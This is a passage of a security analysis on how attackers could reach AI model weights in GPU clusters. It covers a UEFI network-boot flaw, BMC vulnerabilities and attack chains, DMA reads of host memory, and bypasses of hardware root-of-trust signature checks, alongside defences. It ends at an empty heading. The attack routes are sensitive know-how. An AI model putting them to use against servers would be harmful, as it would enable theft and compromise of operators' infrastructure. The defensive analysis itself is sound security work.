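People had many chances to notice the mistake. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* that, according to Anthropic, maintainers had revised the code four times, security auditors had reviewed it, and automated testing projects had covered it. But EDK II's network package had had no designated maintainer since mid-2023.

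CERT/CC's *Vulnerabilities in EDK2 NetworkPkg IP stack implementation* (2024) describes nine similar earlier flaws in the package, known together as PixieFail, some of which could let an attacker run code over the network. SecurityWeek reports that the French security company Quarkslab found them in what it called a "cursory inspection", and lists Microsoft, Arm, AMI, Insyde and Phoenix among the code's users. The package probably has more flaws that nobody has reported.

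Two companies independently found CVE-2026-97631 within about four months, which suggests that a state with good AI models could have found it too. There is no evidence that one did. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reports that EDK II's maintainers now see little benefit in keeping such discoveries secret, since someone else's AI can repeat them with little effort.

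#### The state of patches

TianoCore merged a fix into EDK II's public code on 15 October, a week before the advisory. The advisory page nevertheless still read "Not patched currently" when Baran wrote about it on 28 October. The fix protects a physical server only after the server's maker has built it into new firmware and the operator has installed that firmware. ThreatRoundup summarised the position in early December:

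| Supplier | Status |
|---|---|
| HPE | Fixed firmware for ProLiant Gen10 to Gen12 and several other lines, with builds dated 11 to 13 November |
| Supermicro | Fixed firmware model by model; for many older boards only on request |
| Microsoft (Project Mu, its version of EDK II) | Fixed on 26 October |
| AMD | Refers customers to the maker of their hardware |
| Debian and Ubuntu | Stable releases not yet fixed, or awaiting evaluation |
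| Amazon Linux | AL2 fixed on 30 October; AL2023 not affected |

The Linux distributions are on the list because they supply UEFI firmware for virtual machines. Updating their packages doesn't change the firmware of the physical server underneath.

NVIDIA is not in the list. Its DGX B300 firmware package 26.08.1 seems to date from August, going by the version number, and the public fix came about two months later. If NVIDIA's UEFI includes the PXE driver, as most server firmware does, a DGX B300 on that version may well be vulnerable.

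Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. ThreatRoundup reports the company's estimate that critical UEFI fixes generally take 6 to 12 months or more. An AI company that watches its firmware closely could install fixes much faster, but only after its supplier releases them.

As of early December, there were no reports of attacks that used the flaw. ThreatRoundup counted three public collections of code said to exploit it and cautioned that fake exploits are common.

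### Why clusters that boot over a network are exposed

An attacker who uses CVE-2026-97631 gets code into a server's memory only until the server restarts. To keep code on the server through both a restart and a fresh image, the attacker would have to change firmware such as UEFI. But well-configured firmware locks the UEFI flash against writing before it starts a network boot, and a hardware root of trust may later reject the modified firmware.

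The attacker may not need persistence in the server, though. A GPU server can run for weeks between reboots with a model's weights in its memory, and an attacker who controlled the boot could control Linux for that whole period. Unless the operator uses confidential computing, that control is enough to read the weights.

An attacker with a lasting foothold elsewhere on the network could also repeat the attack, compromising more servers as they boot over the network. If each server in a 2,000-server cluster booted this way once a month, about 67 would do so on an average day. Reinstalling the servers would not help much, because the foothold would be on another machine.

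For clusters like this, loading a fresh image at each boot therefore removes malware from Linux more often, but it also runs the vulnerable code more often. According to a Red Hat statement reported by ThreatRoundup, servers that boot from their own disks or are already running are not exposed to this flaw.

How easily a state could use the flaw depends mostly on whether it can reach the servers while they boot. Baran points out that the attacker can send the message from any distance on the network, not just from the same local segment. But a careful operator keeps the network for installing and booting servers separate from everything else, so an outsider would have to break into that network first. Learning the firmware build is probably easier for a state, at least with commercial servers, since it could buy a server or obtain the maker's update files. Guessing the build wrong would probably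 stop a server from booting, and repeated failures might prompt an investigation.

An attacker who breaks into the server that supplies the boot images may not need a firmware flaw. If the machines don't check signatures, the attacker can put malware in the image and have every server load it. Secure Boot makes this harder, but an image whose kernel passes the check can still contain malicious programs unless the operator has also protected the rest of the image. The malware would return at each boot as long as the altered image stayed in use, even without an implant in the GPU servers' firmware.

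Operators can reduce their exposure before new firmware arrives. ThreatRoundup recommends turning off PXE on machines that boot from a local disk, isolating the networks used to install servers, and filtering out oversized error messages sent to those networks. After PixieFail, Sarvepalli, who wrote CERT/CC's note, advised firmware suppliers to consider moving to more secure methods such as UEFI HTTPS Boot. HTTPS lets a server verify which machine it is downloading from and detect tampering in transit. HTTPS Boot would also avoid the faulty PXE driver if the operator turned PXE off, but the server would still use other parts of the same network package.

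## What an attacker gains from the management controller

An attacker who controls a server's BMC can restart the server at any time and choose what it boots, whereas one who exploits CVE-2026-97631 has to reach the server during the short time it is booting over the network. The BMC also has its own network connection and may offer a way into neighbouring servers, so on a GPU server it is probably a more useful target than UEFI. However, on the BMC chips that many current GPU servers use, controlling the BMC probably doesn't let an attacker read the host's memory undetected.

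### How the BMC compares with UEFI

| | UEFI | BMC |
|---|---|---|
| When it runs | Mainly while the host starts | Whenever the server has power, even with the host off |
| Network access | Usually only during a network boot | Its own connection at all times |
| Control over what boots | Loads the boot software itself | Can restart the host, choose the boot device and supply a disk image |
| Control over host firmware | It is the host firmware | Can install updates to it |
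| Access to host memory | Full while the host starts | Depends on the chip and the server's settings |

How much a BMC can do to its host varies between makers. Moore compiled an inventory of management commands that let the BMC observe or affect the host, drawn from 19 makers' controllers. Of the 1,498 entries, 252 reach the host's processors, memory or boot flash directly, and another 405 change the host's firmware settings or boot order. The most powerful commands are extensions that individual makers added to the standard command set.

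Dell's controllers also present small virtual drives to the host at startup, and the host runs programs from them before the operating system loads. Moore points out that anyone who controls the BMC controls the contents of those drives. This comes from Dell's own documents, not from an attack that someone carried out, but it means the product already includes part of what an attacker would otherwise have to build.

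A BMC is also a good place to stay hidden, as iLOBleed showed. An attacker may not need to alter the firmware. On about four generations of one maker's controllers, Moore could plant code in a configuration backup, which the BMC restores without checking a signature. The code then runs each time the BMC starts, and a reset doesn't remove it. A check of only the firmware image would miss the code.

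### Links between the host and the BMC

Several links connect the host and the BMC inside the server. According to Moore, neither side authenticates the other on any of them. Three kinds of link let the host control the BMC:

- The standard system interface carries management commands and has no login. On OpenBMC, an open-source BMC firmware, anyone with root access on the host can use it to add BMC accounts, change passwords and install firmware.
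- HPE has an interface of its own, which logs the host in automatically with full rights.
- Some BMC chips from ASPEED, a Taiwanese company that supplies many server makers, contain hardware bridges through which the host can read and write all of the BMC's memory.

An attacker who controls the baseboard management controller (BMC) can use it as a keyboard, screen and USB drive for the host. On some servers, the attacker can also use it to read or write the host's memory through direct memory access (DMA).

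Three researchers disclosed the vulnerability in the ASPEED bridges, CVE-2019-6260, in January 2019 under the name Pantsdown. To exploit it, an attacker needs root on the host but no BMC account, and the attack sends no traffic over the management network. Because the bridges also reach the BMC's flash chip, an attacker could use them to install an implant there. Firmware can disable each bridge, but Moore notes that manufacturers kept shipping affected machines for years and that an attacker may be able to clear the protective settings later. It is less clear which chips are affected. Moore's Black Hat slides say the AST2400 and AST2500 ship with the bridges enabled, and the DEF CON slides from the same month add the newer AST2600.

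Moving from the host to the BMC and moving from the BMC to the host are useful to different attackers. Someone with root on a GPU server can already read the weights there, unless the operator uses confidential computing. Taking over the BMC would give this attacker a foothold that survives a reinstall, and perhaps a route to other servers. Someone who starts on the management network has no access to the weights at first and needs the BMC to get into the host.

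Moore describes how an attack could also start from a component inside the server. The BMC regularly requests identifying information from network cards, GPUs and power supplies over a shared bus, and it cannot verify which device sent a reply. Some BMC firmware also uses the lengths a component reports without checking them, which can cause memory errors. A network card with malicious firmware might therefore be able to attack the BMC. This would be most useful to a state that can tamper with parts before delivery, as the NSA did with whole servers.

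### Flaws in AMI's firmware

Besides UEFI firmware, AMI sells server makers a BMC firmware called MegaRAC. The most detailed public test of what an attacker could do with such firmware is by NVIDIA researchers Alexander Tereshkin and Adam Zabrocki, who presented it in 2023. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* summarises the work. Without the source code, the researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in MegaRAC and wrote working exploits for nine.

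One flaw let an attacker run code on the BMC without logging in. The firmware had none of the usual protections against memory errors, such as loading programs at random addresses, so the exploit was not difficult to write. Other flaws required a login, including one that exposed the user database. The team could decrypt the passwords in it because the firmware stored the keys alongside them.

The team then used the BMC to get into the host in two ways:

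- Through the remote console, they changed the boot loader's settings and got a command line on the host's operating system without a password. Secure Boot was off on this machine. NVIDIA says an attacker could otherwise turn it off through the BMC, provided that no password protects the UEFI settings.
- Through a programming interface, they read and wrote the host's UEFI flash chip directly. They used this to change stored settings and disable Secure Boot, and confirmed that it worked.

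The second result is more serious because it doesn't require Secure Boot to be off or the UEFI settings to be unprotected. The researchers report changing settings, not installing a UEFI implant. The same access could be enough for an implant, depending on whether a separate chip checks the UEFI code before it runs.

AMI fixed the flaws and coordinated updates with its customers, including NVIDIA, but people kept finding more. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* describes CVE-2024-54085, a flaw that lets a remote attacker bypass MegaRAC's login. Eclypsium disclosed it in March 2025, and AMI gave it the maximum severity score of 10.0. According to Censys' *July 2 Advisory*, the flaw is in the Redfish Host Interface. Redfish is the modern, web-based way to manage servers, and the host interface is the part meant for requests from the BMC's own host. In effect, an attacker on the network can make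 a request look as if it came from the host, which the BMC trusts.

CISA (2025) listed this flaw as exploited that June, making it the first BMC flaw in its catalogue, but attackers had used others before. According to Moore's history, ransomware came in through BMCs in 2018, and MegaRAC's source code leaked in 2021 after criminals broke into a company that had it. Anyone with that code can look for flaws more easily than NVIDIA's team could.

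### Moore's 2026 study

In August 2026 Moore presented the largest public study of BMC security so far. With help from AI models, the project examined 282 firmware versions from 40 makers, testing some in emulators and some on nine physical servers. It also scanned for BMCs on the public internet and on internal networks. *Out of band, out of mind* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the internal sample came from customers of runZero, the security company Moore co-founded.

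| Measure | Public internet | Internal networks |
|---|---|---|
| BMCs counted | 82,455 | 130,430 |
| Open to attack without a credential, through flaws known before the study | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| The same, including the study's new flaws | 22.9% | 29.2% |
| Gave out a password hash to anyone who asked | 18.6% | 47.4% |

The percentages are shares of all the remote-management devices in each sample. The internet sample includes some power and console equipment, while the internal sample is almost all BMCs. At DEF CON, Moore used a different measure that also counted weak and default passwords. By that measure, the share of devices that were trivial to exploit rose from 8% to 21% on the internet and from 12% to 30% on internal networks. On either measure, roughly one in five devices on the internet and three in ten on internal networks were easy to break into.

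Devices on the public internet look safer in these figures partly because the total includes decoys. About 22% of the devices that answered the public scan appeared to be traps set by security researchers. Moore counted them but did not test them for flaws. Without them, the share open to attack would be about 29%, nearly the same as on internal networks.

IPMI, the older protocol for managing servers, also requires a BMC to send a hash of an account's password to anyone who names that account. An attacker can then guess passwords offline, where no lockout applies. Dan Farmer described this problem in 2013, and makers can't fix it without departing from the standard. A long random password makes the hash useless to an attacker, and turning IPMI off avoids the problem.

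These rates can't be applied directly to frontier AI companies, because runZero's customers are a mix of ordinary organisations, and a company worried about state attackers has probably done more than most of them to protect itself. But expensive hardware isn't always carefully managed. Kerner reports that some of the exposed machines held a million dollars' worth of GPUs and had a web login with no password.

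#### What the 123 findings show

The study confirmed 123 vulnerabilities across 31 makers. Moore rated nine of the vulnerabilities as critical and 14 as high. H3C and Dell had 12 each, Huawei and Supermicro nine each, and HPE eight. Lantronix and Eaton, better known for console and power equipment than for servers, had 20 between them. By August the team had drafted 35 advisories for eight makers, and most of the flaws had no patch. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* also lists AMI's MegaRAC and Fujitsu's controllers as affected.

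Most of the findings require a valid login to exploit. But Moore found four combinations of flaws, in firmware from three makers, that let an attacker without a login gain administrator rights on the BMC.

Moore broke a full attack into steps, from a first session on the BMC to running code on the host, and the evidence is weaker for the later steps. The team bypassed logins and ran its own code on physical BMCs, in one case before logging in. Moore describes getting from there into the firmware as tough, and into the host as tougher still. Moore calls access to host memory proven on HPE's iLO 4 and a work in progress on ASPEED chips.

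#### OpenBMC and BlueField-3

The OpenBMC results may matter most in the long run. Moore expects OpenBMC to become the standard BMC firmware and lists Supermicro, Dell, NVIDIA, H3C and the largest cloud providers among its users. A flaw in the shared code can therefore affect many brands at once, as a flaw in EDK II can.

On 15 September 2026 Moore's company disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI code that let an attacker bypass the login and gain higher privileges. One lets an attacker take over another user's open session. Another is that the BMC may check a login against a default key instead of the user's real password. In 2021 Google's researchers had found a login bypass in the same part of OpenBMC, also with a severity score of 10.0. An attacker can exploit these flaws only if IPMI is on and reachable.

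Moore's summary of attack chains lists NVIDIA's BlueField-3 card among seven platforms, but not every step necessarily worked on it. NVIDIA bases the card's BMC software on OpenBMC, so the OpenBMC flaws may well apply to it unless NVIDIA has changed the code or the operator has turned IPMI off. On a DGX B300, these cards carry data from network storage, including the weights. An attacker who got from the card's BMC into the card itself could see the weights as they arrived, unless the operator had encrypted the files or the connection.

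### The BMCs in current GPU servers

Much of the best-known BMC research concerns HPE's iLO 4, two generations behind the iLO 6 controllers in Moore's sample. To judge what an attacker could do to a current GPU server, it helps to know which chip and firmware the server has.

| Servers | BMC firmware | BMC chip |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA DGX H100 | Probably AMI MegaRAC, adapted by NVIDIA | Probably ASPEED |
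| NVIDIA GB200 compute trays | NVIDIA's version of OpenBMC | ASPEED AST2600 |
| Supermicro servers of the H13 generation | Supermicro's own | ASPEED AST2600 |
| Dell's newest servers | iDRAC 10 | Nuvoton |
| HPE servers | iLO | HPE's own |
| Large cloud providers' own designs | Often OpenBMC | Varies |

Some of this is inference. NVIDIA says that the DGX H100 depends on a BMC and that some NVIDIA products use AMI's firmware, but it doesn't name the server that its researchers attacked. The entry for the GB200 trays is based on a description of that board in the Linux kernel's source code. Moore's team ran Dell's iDRAC 10 firmware on an emulated Nuvoton board, which is good evidence that iDRAC 10 uses a chip from the same family.

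The AST2600 seems to be the most common management controller chip in recent servers. Moore's team got six firmware images from four makers to boot on a single emulated AST2600 board. The AST2600 is therefore a reasonable guess for the DGX B300 too, though some new servers may use its successor, the AST2700, which Moore's results on host memory don't cover.

### Reading host memory from the BMC

If a BMC could read all of the host's memory, an attacker who controlled the BMC could search for the weights, or the keys that decrypt them, without going through Linux or leaving anything in the host's logs. Researchers have shown that this is possible, but mostly on older hardware.

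#### HPE iLO 4

In the clearest demonstration, from 2019, three researchers used an iLO 4 management controller to read the encryption keys from the memory of a server locked by NotPetya, malware that encrypted disks and locked users out. Their purpose was defensive, and they didn't need a login or any software on the host. Nicolas Iooss showed similar access from Dell's iDRAC the same year.

According to Moore's slides, the iLO 4 has access to a 16 MB window of host memory, which is tiny compared with a 2 TB model. But if the host has loaded HPE's standard Linux driver, Moore says, an attacker on the BMC can reach all of the host's memory. Moore has packaged the technique for use with an existing memory-reading tool, so using it no longer takes much expertise.

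#### ASPEED AST2500 and AST2600

On the AST2500, an attacker who controls the BMC can make it start DMA transfers to the host. These reach only the first 4 GiB of memory addresses, or about 0.2% of the total on a server with 2 TB of memory. That range might still contain something useful, such as part of the kernel or a buffer that data passes through, but the attacker can't choose what is there.

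The AST2600 is harder to use in this way because the BMC can't easily get permission to start DMA transfers. Moore found another link through which the BMC can write to any address in host memory, but it can't read host memory that way. Write access could in principle be enough, since an attacker who alters the right part of the kernel controls the machine. But the attacker would have to write without knowing where the kernel is in memory, and a mistake would probably crash the server.

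#### The IOMMU

The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach by DMA. If it is on and properly configured, it stops the BMC from using DMA to reach memory that the operating system hasn't assigned to it. Moore, whose work is mostly about how weak BMC defences are, concedes that the IOMMU can make a real difference.

The IOMMU does not always protect memory from the BMC. Operators of GPU servers sometimes turn it off, or let devices bypass it, because it can slow transfers between GPUs, network cards and storage. A hypervisor (software that runs several virtual machines on one server) may also map a virtual machine's memory in a way that exposes it to the BMC. An attacker who can change the host's firmware settings from the BMC may also be able to turn the IOMMU off, which Moore has explored on Supermicro boards. This requires a reboot, which clears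 whatever was in memory at the time.

Confidential computing is a stronger defence against this attack, since even a BMC with unrestricted DMA would get only encrypted data from a protected virtual machine.

#### Why an attacker may not need it

Reading the server's memory through the BMC appeals to an attacker because it is hard to notice. An attacker who can restart the server and interfere with its startup, as NVIDIA's team did, can instead take over Linux and wait for the server to load the weights again. An implant in the BMC could wait for the operator's next planned restart, so the attacker wouldn't have to force one.

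This is easier to notice than a silent memory read. An unplanned restart interrupts the server's work, and an inventory check or attestation (a signed report of what a machine has loaded, which another machine verifies) can reveal a changed Secure Boot setting or boot order. But servers in large clusters fail often, so one extra restart may not attract much attention. For now, this looks like the more practical route from a BMC to the weights on AST2600 servers. Its success depends mostly on Secure Boot and on the checks that a hardware root of trust performs.

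### What a separate management network stops

Large clusters normally keep their BMCs on a separate management network, as NVIDIA does in its reference deployment. This is a strong defence against outsiders, because an attacker on the internet or on an employee's laptop must first get onto that network to use CVE-2024-54085 or a login bypass in OpenBMC. The 82,455 BMCs on the public internet are therefore largely irrelevant to a well-run cluster. The remaining attacks come from inside the server, from neighbouring BMCs and from the software that manages the BMCs.

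#### Shared network ports

Many servers let the BMC share a network port with the host. Both then use one cable and one switch port, and the access rules on that switch port were probably written for the host. Kerner explains that a BMC can join the shared port's network by accident, because it may request an address there if its configuration resets. An attacker can also put it there deliberately. On Dell, Lenovo and Cisco servers, an IPMI command run with administrator rights switches the BMC between its own port and the shared one.

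Operators can avoid most of this by using dedicated ports, as on the DGX B300, and checking that no BMC responds on the ordinary network.

#### Access from the host

Network isolation doesn't block the links between the host and the BMC inside the server. An attacker with root on a GPU server can send commands to its BMC through the system interface or, on some machines, through the ASPEED bridges. Many servers also have an internal network connection between the host and the BMC that doesn't pass through any switch.

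An attacker who controls a server's BMC also gains access to the management network it is on. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) points out that GPU clouds can have thousands of servers on shared management networks, where one compromised BMC may lead to others. The CERT Coordination Center's *BMC software fails to validate IPMI session* (2024) describes a flaw that would help the attacker spread this way, because it lets anyone who can reach the BMC network hijack an administrator's IPMI session and run any command in it.

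In a cluster of 2,000 servers with one flat management network, an attacker who got root on a single server might be able to attack the other 1,999 BMCs and, through them, their hosts. Moore recommends giving each BMC its own virtual network where possible, so that it can talk only to the management servers. The attacker would then have to compromise a management server before reaching the other BMCs.

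Operators who rent out whole physical servers have the most reason to worry about attacks from the host, because each customer has root. Moore reports that such providers disable the system interface for this reason. AI companies that run their own clusters may see less need to disable it, but an attacker who breaks into one of their servers is in the same position as a hostile customer.

#### Management software

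Some software has to reach every BMC in order to do its job. Recent flaws in two such programs show how an attacker could use it to cross the isolation:

- Ironic is the part of the OpenStack cloud software that installs operating systems on physical servers. According to OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026), a user with permission to deploy a server could send raw commands to that server's BMC.
- NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller automates the management of physical servers. Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports 14 flaws that NVIDIA disclosed on 22 September. The worst was a set of credentials built into the software, with a severity score of 9.8. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in version 2.0.

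An attacker who takes over a program like this may not need any flaw in the BMCs, since the program normally has valid credentials for them.

#### Neglect behind the firewall

Operators may also take less care of BMCs that are isolated. Moore found 694 HPE servers in use that still had their factory passwords, and only six of them were on the public internet. Internal BMCs were also more than twice as likely as public ones to give out password hashes. Part of the gap arises because the public figures include decoys, and part because attackers and scanners soon find badly secured machines on the internet, so fewer of them stay there.

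Moore advises turning IPMI off and managing servers only through Redfish. That removes the hash problem and most of the new login bypasses, but Redfish has flaws too, including CVE-2024-54085. Moore also recommends disabling the host's system interface and blocking the Linux drivers that use it. An attacker with root can usually unblock the drivers, so disabling the interface in the BMC's own settings is more reliable, provided the attacker has no other way to change those settings.

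## How hardware roots of trust check firmware, and how they have failed

An attacker who can write to the flash chip that holds BMC or UEFI firmware still has to get the server to run the altered firmware. A hardware root of trust is meant to prevent this. It is a chip, or part of one, whose fixed code and keys check other firmware before it runs. A good one would probably have stopped MoonBounce and iLOBleed. But researchers have bypassed the checks on servers from Supermicro and HPE, and an attacker who takes over a BMC after a clean boot and stays in its memory doesn't have to bypass them.

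### How a server boots with a separate root-of-trust chip

Google has published one of the more detailed accounts of such a chip. According to Google's *Titan hardware chip*, Titan sits between a processor and the flash that holds the processor's boot firmware. The processor can be the host's CPU, a BMC or an accelerator. When the machine powers on:

1. Titan holds the processor in reset, so that it can't run anything. Meanwhile Titan runs code from its own read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture.
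2. Titan tests its own memory, checks the signature on its own firmware and loads that firmware.
3. The firmware checks the signature on the contents of the processor's boot flash. The processor can't read the flash until this check succeeds.
4. Titan releases the processor, which starts to boot.
5. The processor's firmware can measure each further piece of boot software and send the results to Titan.

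Measured boot records a cryptographic hash of the software, called a measurement. This hash is a short number that changes if anyone alters even one bit.

On a server where root-of-trust chips cover both the BMC and the host, this sequence happens twice. The BMC normally goes first, because it starts as soon as the server has power.

The signature check stops altered firmware from running. Measurement records what software the server runs without blocking any of it, so the measurements are useful only if someone compares them with the right values and acts on the result.

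Most servers also have a TPM, which stores measurements, but a standard TPM doesn't hold the processor in reset or read the flash itself. It depends on the first firmware that runs to send it correct measurements, and an implant in that firmware could send false ones.

### How another machine checks the result

Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* describes how the company uses attestation across its data centres. Many of its machines have several roots of trust, such as one for the main processor and another for a network card.

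Before Google's job scheduler gives a machine work, it fetches a signed policy that lists the roots of trust the machine should contain and the measurements each should report. It then sends each root of trust a new random number. Each one signs this number together with its measurements, so an attacker can't reuse an old report. If everything matches, the machine receives the short-lived credentials it needs for the job. Otherwise, it gets no jobs or user data.

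The BMC often carries these messages, but an implant in the BMC would gain little from that. It can't forge a report because it doesn't have the root of trust's private key. If it blocked the request, the machine would fail the check. It also can't substitute a report from a clean server, because the policy names the individual chip.

Google adds a second safeguard, which works without a scheduler requesting a check. Each machine has a credential that proves its identity to other machines, and Google encrypts it so that Titan will decrypt it only if the machine has booted approved versions of its firmware and kernel. A server with a detected implant therefore can't take part in the cluster.

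### Protection, detection and recovery

Many manufacturers design their firmware security around NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, which the US standards agency published in May 2018 as SP 800-193. The guidelines divide the work into three parts:

- Protection keeps unauthorised changes out of the firmware. Titan contributes to this by checking the signature on an update before the update can reach the flash.
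- Detection finds altered firmware before it runs, as Titan does while it holds the processor in reset.
- Recovery replaces altered firmware with a good copy.

All three failed with iLOBleed. The attackers got their code into the firmware, no hardware root of trust checked it at startup, and the implant faked the updates that should have removed it.

The guidelines cover more than UEFI. *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience*, a summary by the firmware supplier AMI, lists management controllers, storage devices, network controllers and graphics processors among the parts they cover. The guidelines also define three grades for whole machines. A platform is "Protected" if all its critical devices meet the protection guidelines, "Recoverable" if all of them can detect corruption and recover from it, and "Resilient" if all of them meet every guideline.

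One compliant chip isn't enough to make a server resilient. A GPU server with excellent checks on its BMC and UEFI firmware could still fall short because of its drives or network cards.

### What the main designs cover

| Design | Form | What it covers | Where it is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan | Separate chip | Boot firmware of the processor it sits beside: a CPU, a BMC or an accelerator | Google's data centres |
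| Cerberus | Separate chip | Host firmware, BMC and peripherals such as network cards | Microsoft's Azure cloud |
| Nitro | Controller card and a security chip on the main board | UEFI or BIOS, BMC and other system firmware | Amazon's cloud servers |
| Caliptra | Block inside a larger chip | The CPU, GPU, drive controller or other chip that contains it | Chips whose makers choose to include it |
| OpenTitan | Open-source design for a separate chip | Depends on the product | Chromebooks, with Google's data centres to follow |
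| NVIDIA's external roots of trust | Separate chips | BMC, UEFI and some GPU-tray and switch components | DGX servers and rack-scale systems |

The Cerberus chip checks firmware against a list of permitted versions. Microsoft's *Project Cerberus* says the chip sends measurements to a Host Attestation Service, which decides whether a server may join the Azure fleet.

Nitro helps most against attacks that start from the BMC. As AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains, the Nitro Controller first checks its own software, then the BIOS, the BMC and the other system firmware. A security chip holds the CPUs and the BMC in reset until these checks are done. While the server runs, the chip also intercepts attempted writes to firmware storage, so a customer with root on a whole physical server can't reflash it. The chip also sits on the PCIe link between the BMC and the host, and AWS can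 firewall that link. This should stop a BMC from reading or writing host memory the way Moore explored on ASPEED chips.

Caliptra is a root-of-trust block that a manufacturer can build into a CPU, GPU or drive controller, so that identity and measurement come from inside the package rather than from a separate chip. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) names AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA as the founding companies. Google is promoting Caliptra partly because it makes one physical attack harder, in which someone places a device on the wires between a CPU and a separate root-of-trust chip to obtain the machine's decrypted credential. Google uses Caliptra inside individual chips together with Titan, which sits between the boot flash and the main processors.

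The first version of Caliptra provided only identity and measurement, according to *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post (Bryankel, 2025). Version 2.1, released in October 2025, is a more complete root of trust. It also lets a device's owner endorse the code that runs on it, according to CHIPS Alliance (2025). But this release was a chip design, and designs usually take years to reach large numbers of servers.

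OpenTitan has got further. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that Chromebooks with the chip were on sale and that Google expected to deploy it in its data centres later in the year. Anyone can inspect the design, which helps both defenders and attackers. In *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*, the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC describes testing the chips under a strong attack model, which led to several hardening measures.

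#### NVIDIA's boards

NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* lists one external root of trust for the host BMC, one for UEFI and another on the GPU tray. It also lists firmware for power supplies, drives, network cards, PCIe switches and retimers (chips that clean up signals on long connections), but not a separate root of trust for each. Some of these parts check their own firmware. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says its ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network cards and the BlueField-3 support attestation. An operator would find it harder to verify the power supplies or another company's drives.

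GPUs also have their own root of trust. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller* says that an external chip and the GPU's boot code both check the firmware of one of the GPU's security processors.

NVIDIA documents attestation in most detail for the switch trays of its GB200 racks. In these trays, external roots of trust cover the BMC, the UEFI, a programmable logic chip and the NVSwitch chips, while a TPM covers the boot loaders and some UEFI settings. NVIDIA stores two copies of the firmware for each component with an external root of trust, and the root of trust reports on both, so an attacker can't hide an implant in the spare copy and wait for the component to switch to it.

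### How attackers can get past the check

#### Supermicro's signature check

The best-documented recent failure is in Supermicro's BMC firmware. NVIDIA researchers found the first flaw, CVE-2024-10237, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes two later findings by Binarly: a way around the fix (CVE-2025-7937) and a similar flaw in other Supermicro products (CVE-2025-6198).

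When an administrator uploads new firmware, the BMC hashes the signed parts of the file and checks the result against the manufacturer's signature. But the list of which parts to hash was in the file itself. An attacker could get past the check without breaking the cryptography, by changing the list so that the hash still covered all the genuine content while the BMC ran something else.

Binarly tested CVE-2025-6198 on the X13SEM-F, a board that Supermicro advertises as having a BMC root of trust. The board ran an altered BMC kernel because the root of trust checked only the bootloader at startup and never checked the kernel.

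Supermicro needed several attempts to fix these flaws. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) describes how Binarly also bypassed the fixes for both. One of the bypasses worked on a board whether or not its root of trust was on. Supermicro released new patches in January 2026, a year after the first. Binarly examined the code and concluded that the new patches solved the problem, with two reservations. Supermicro had not changed its signing keys. Also, the new check on the X13SEM-F runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system, while the older code ran in a more protected environment, so an attacker with root on the BMC might be able to bypass the check.

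To exploit these flaws, an attacker must already have administrator access to the BMC or, as Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* points out, trick an administrator into installing the file. Someone who has taken over a BMC through a login bypass could use the flaws to make their temporary access lasting.

In *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* (Goodin, 2025), Binarly's founder, Alex Matrosov, says the flaws affect servers in AI data centres. This is plausible because Supermicro sells many GPU servers and uses the same methods across much of its range, but Binarly's published demonstrations used two single-processor boards, not eight-GPU servers. CISA's September 2025 assessment of CVE-2025-7937, reproduced by GCVE (2025), recorded no exploitation.

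#### HPE's iLO 5

HPE introduced what it calls a silicon root of trust with iLO 5, the BMC in its Gen10 servers. The controller boots in five stages: code fixed in the chip, two bootloaders, an operating system, and an application image. In *HPE iLO 5 security*, Gazet, Périgaud and Czarny report that they had earlier found a critical flaw in this process that let them load a rogue application image. An attacker who controls the applications controls most of what the BMC does, even if the code in the chip is flawless.

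In 2020, HPE began encrypting its iLO 5 firmware releases. The three researchers worked out the encryption and showed that firmware tampering and supply-chain attacks were still possible. Encryption makes firmware harder to study, which would slow a small group more than a state agency with a hundred people.

This makes it a little more plausible that attackers had tampered with firmware on some Gen10 servers, as the Amnpardaz representative wrote in 2022, but it is not evidence that they used this flaw. HPE has since released newer controllers, and the results for iLO 5 may not apply to them.

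#### Old firmware with a valid signature

A valid signature shows who released a piece of firmware but doesn't show that the firmware is safe. After a manufacturer fixes a flaw, the old version still has a valid signature, so an attacker may be able to reinstall it and exploit the flaw. The Amnpardaz representative described attackers doing this to older iLO controllers. Ivanov found in 2025 that the X13SEM-F also accepted older BMC firmware.

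Supermicro's 2026 fix blocks this, but partly by accident, because older firmware versions stored some of their contents in places that the new check no longer allows. Ivanov therefore still wanted Supermicro to change its keys, so that new firmware could reject everything signed with the old ones.

Google guards against downgrades of Titan's own firmware by tying encryption keys to firmware versions. Version 8 can obtain the keys for versions 1 to 8, but version 7 can't obtain the key for version 8. If Google finds a serious flaw in version 7, it releases version 8 and issues new machine credentials that only version 8 can decrypt. An attacker could still put version 7 back on a chip, but the machine then couldn't join the cluster.

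Downgrades matter less if operators install updates quickly and require the current version. According to NVIDIA's guide, updating a DGX H100 or H200 from the March 2026 release takes about 80 minutes if the operator updates components in parallel. Even if the servers do no work during the update, a cluster of 2,000 would lose about 2,700 server-hours, or roughly 0.2% of its monthly capacity. Lost computing time is therefore not a strong reason to wait, although an operator may want to test new firmware first.

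#### Leaked signing keys

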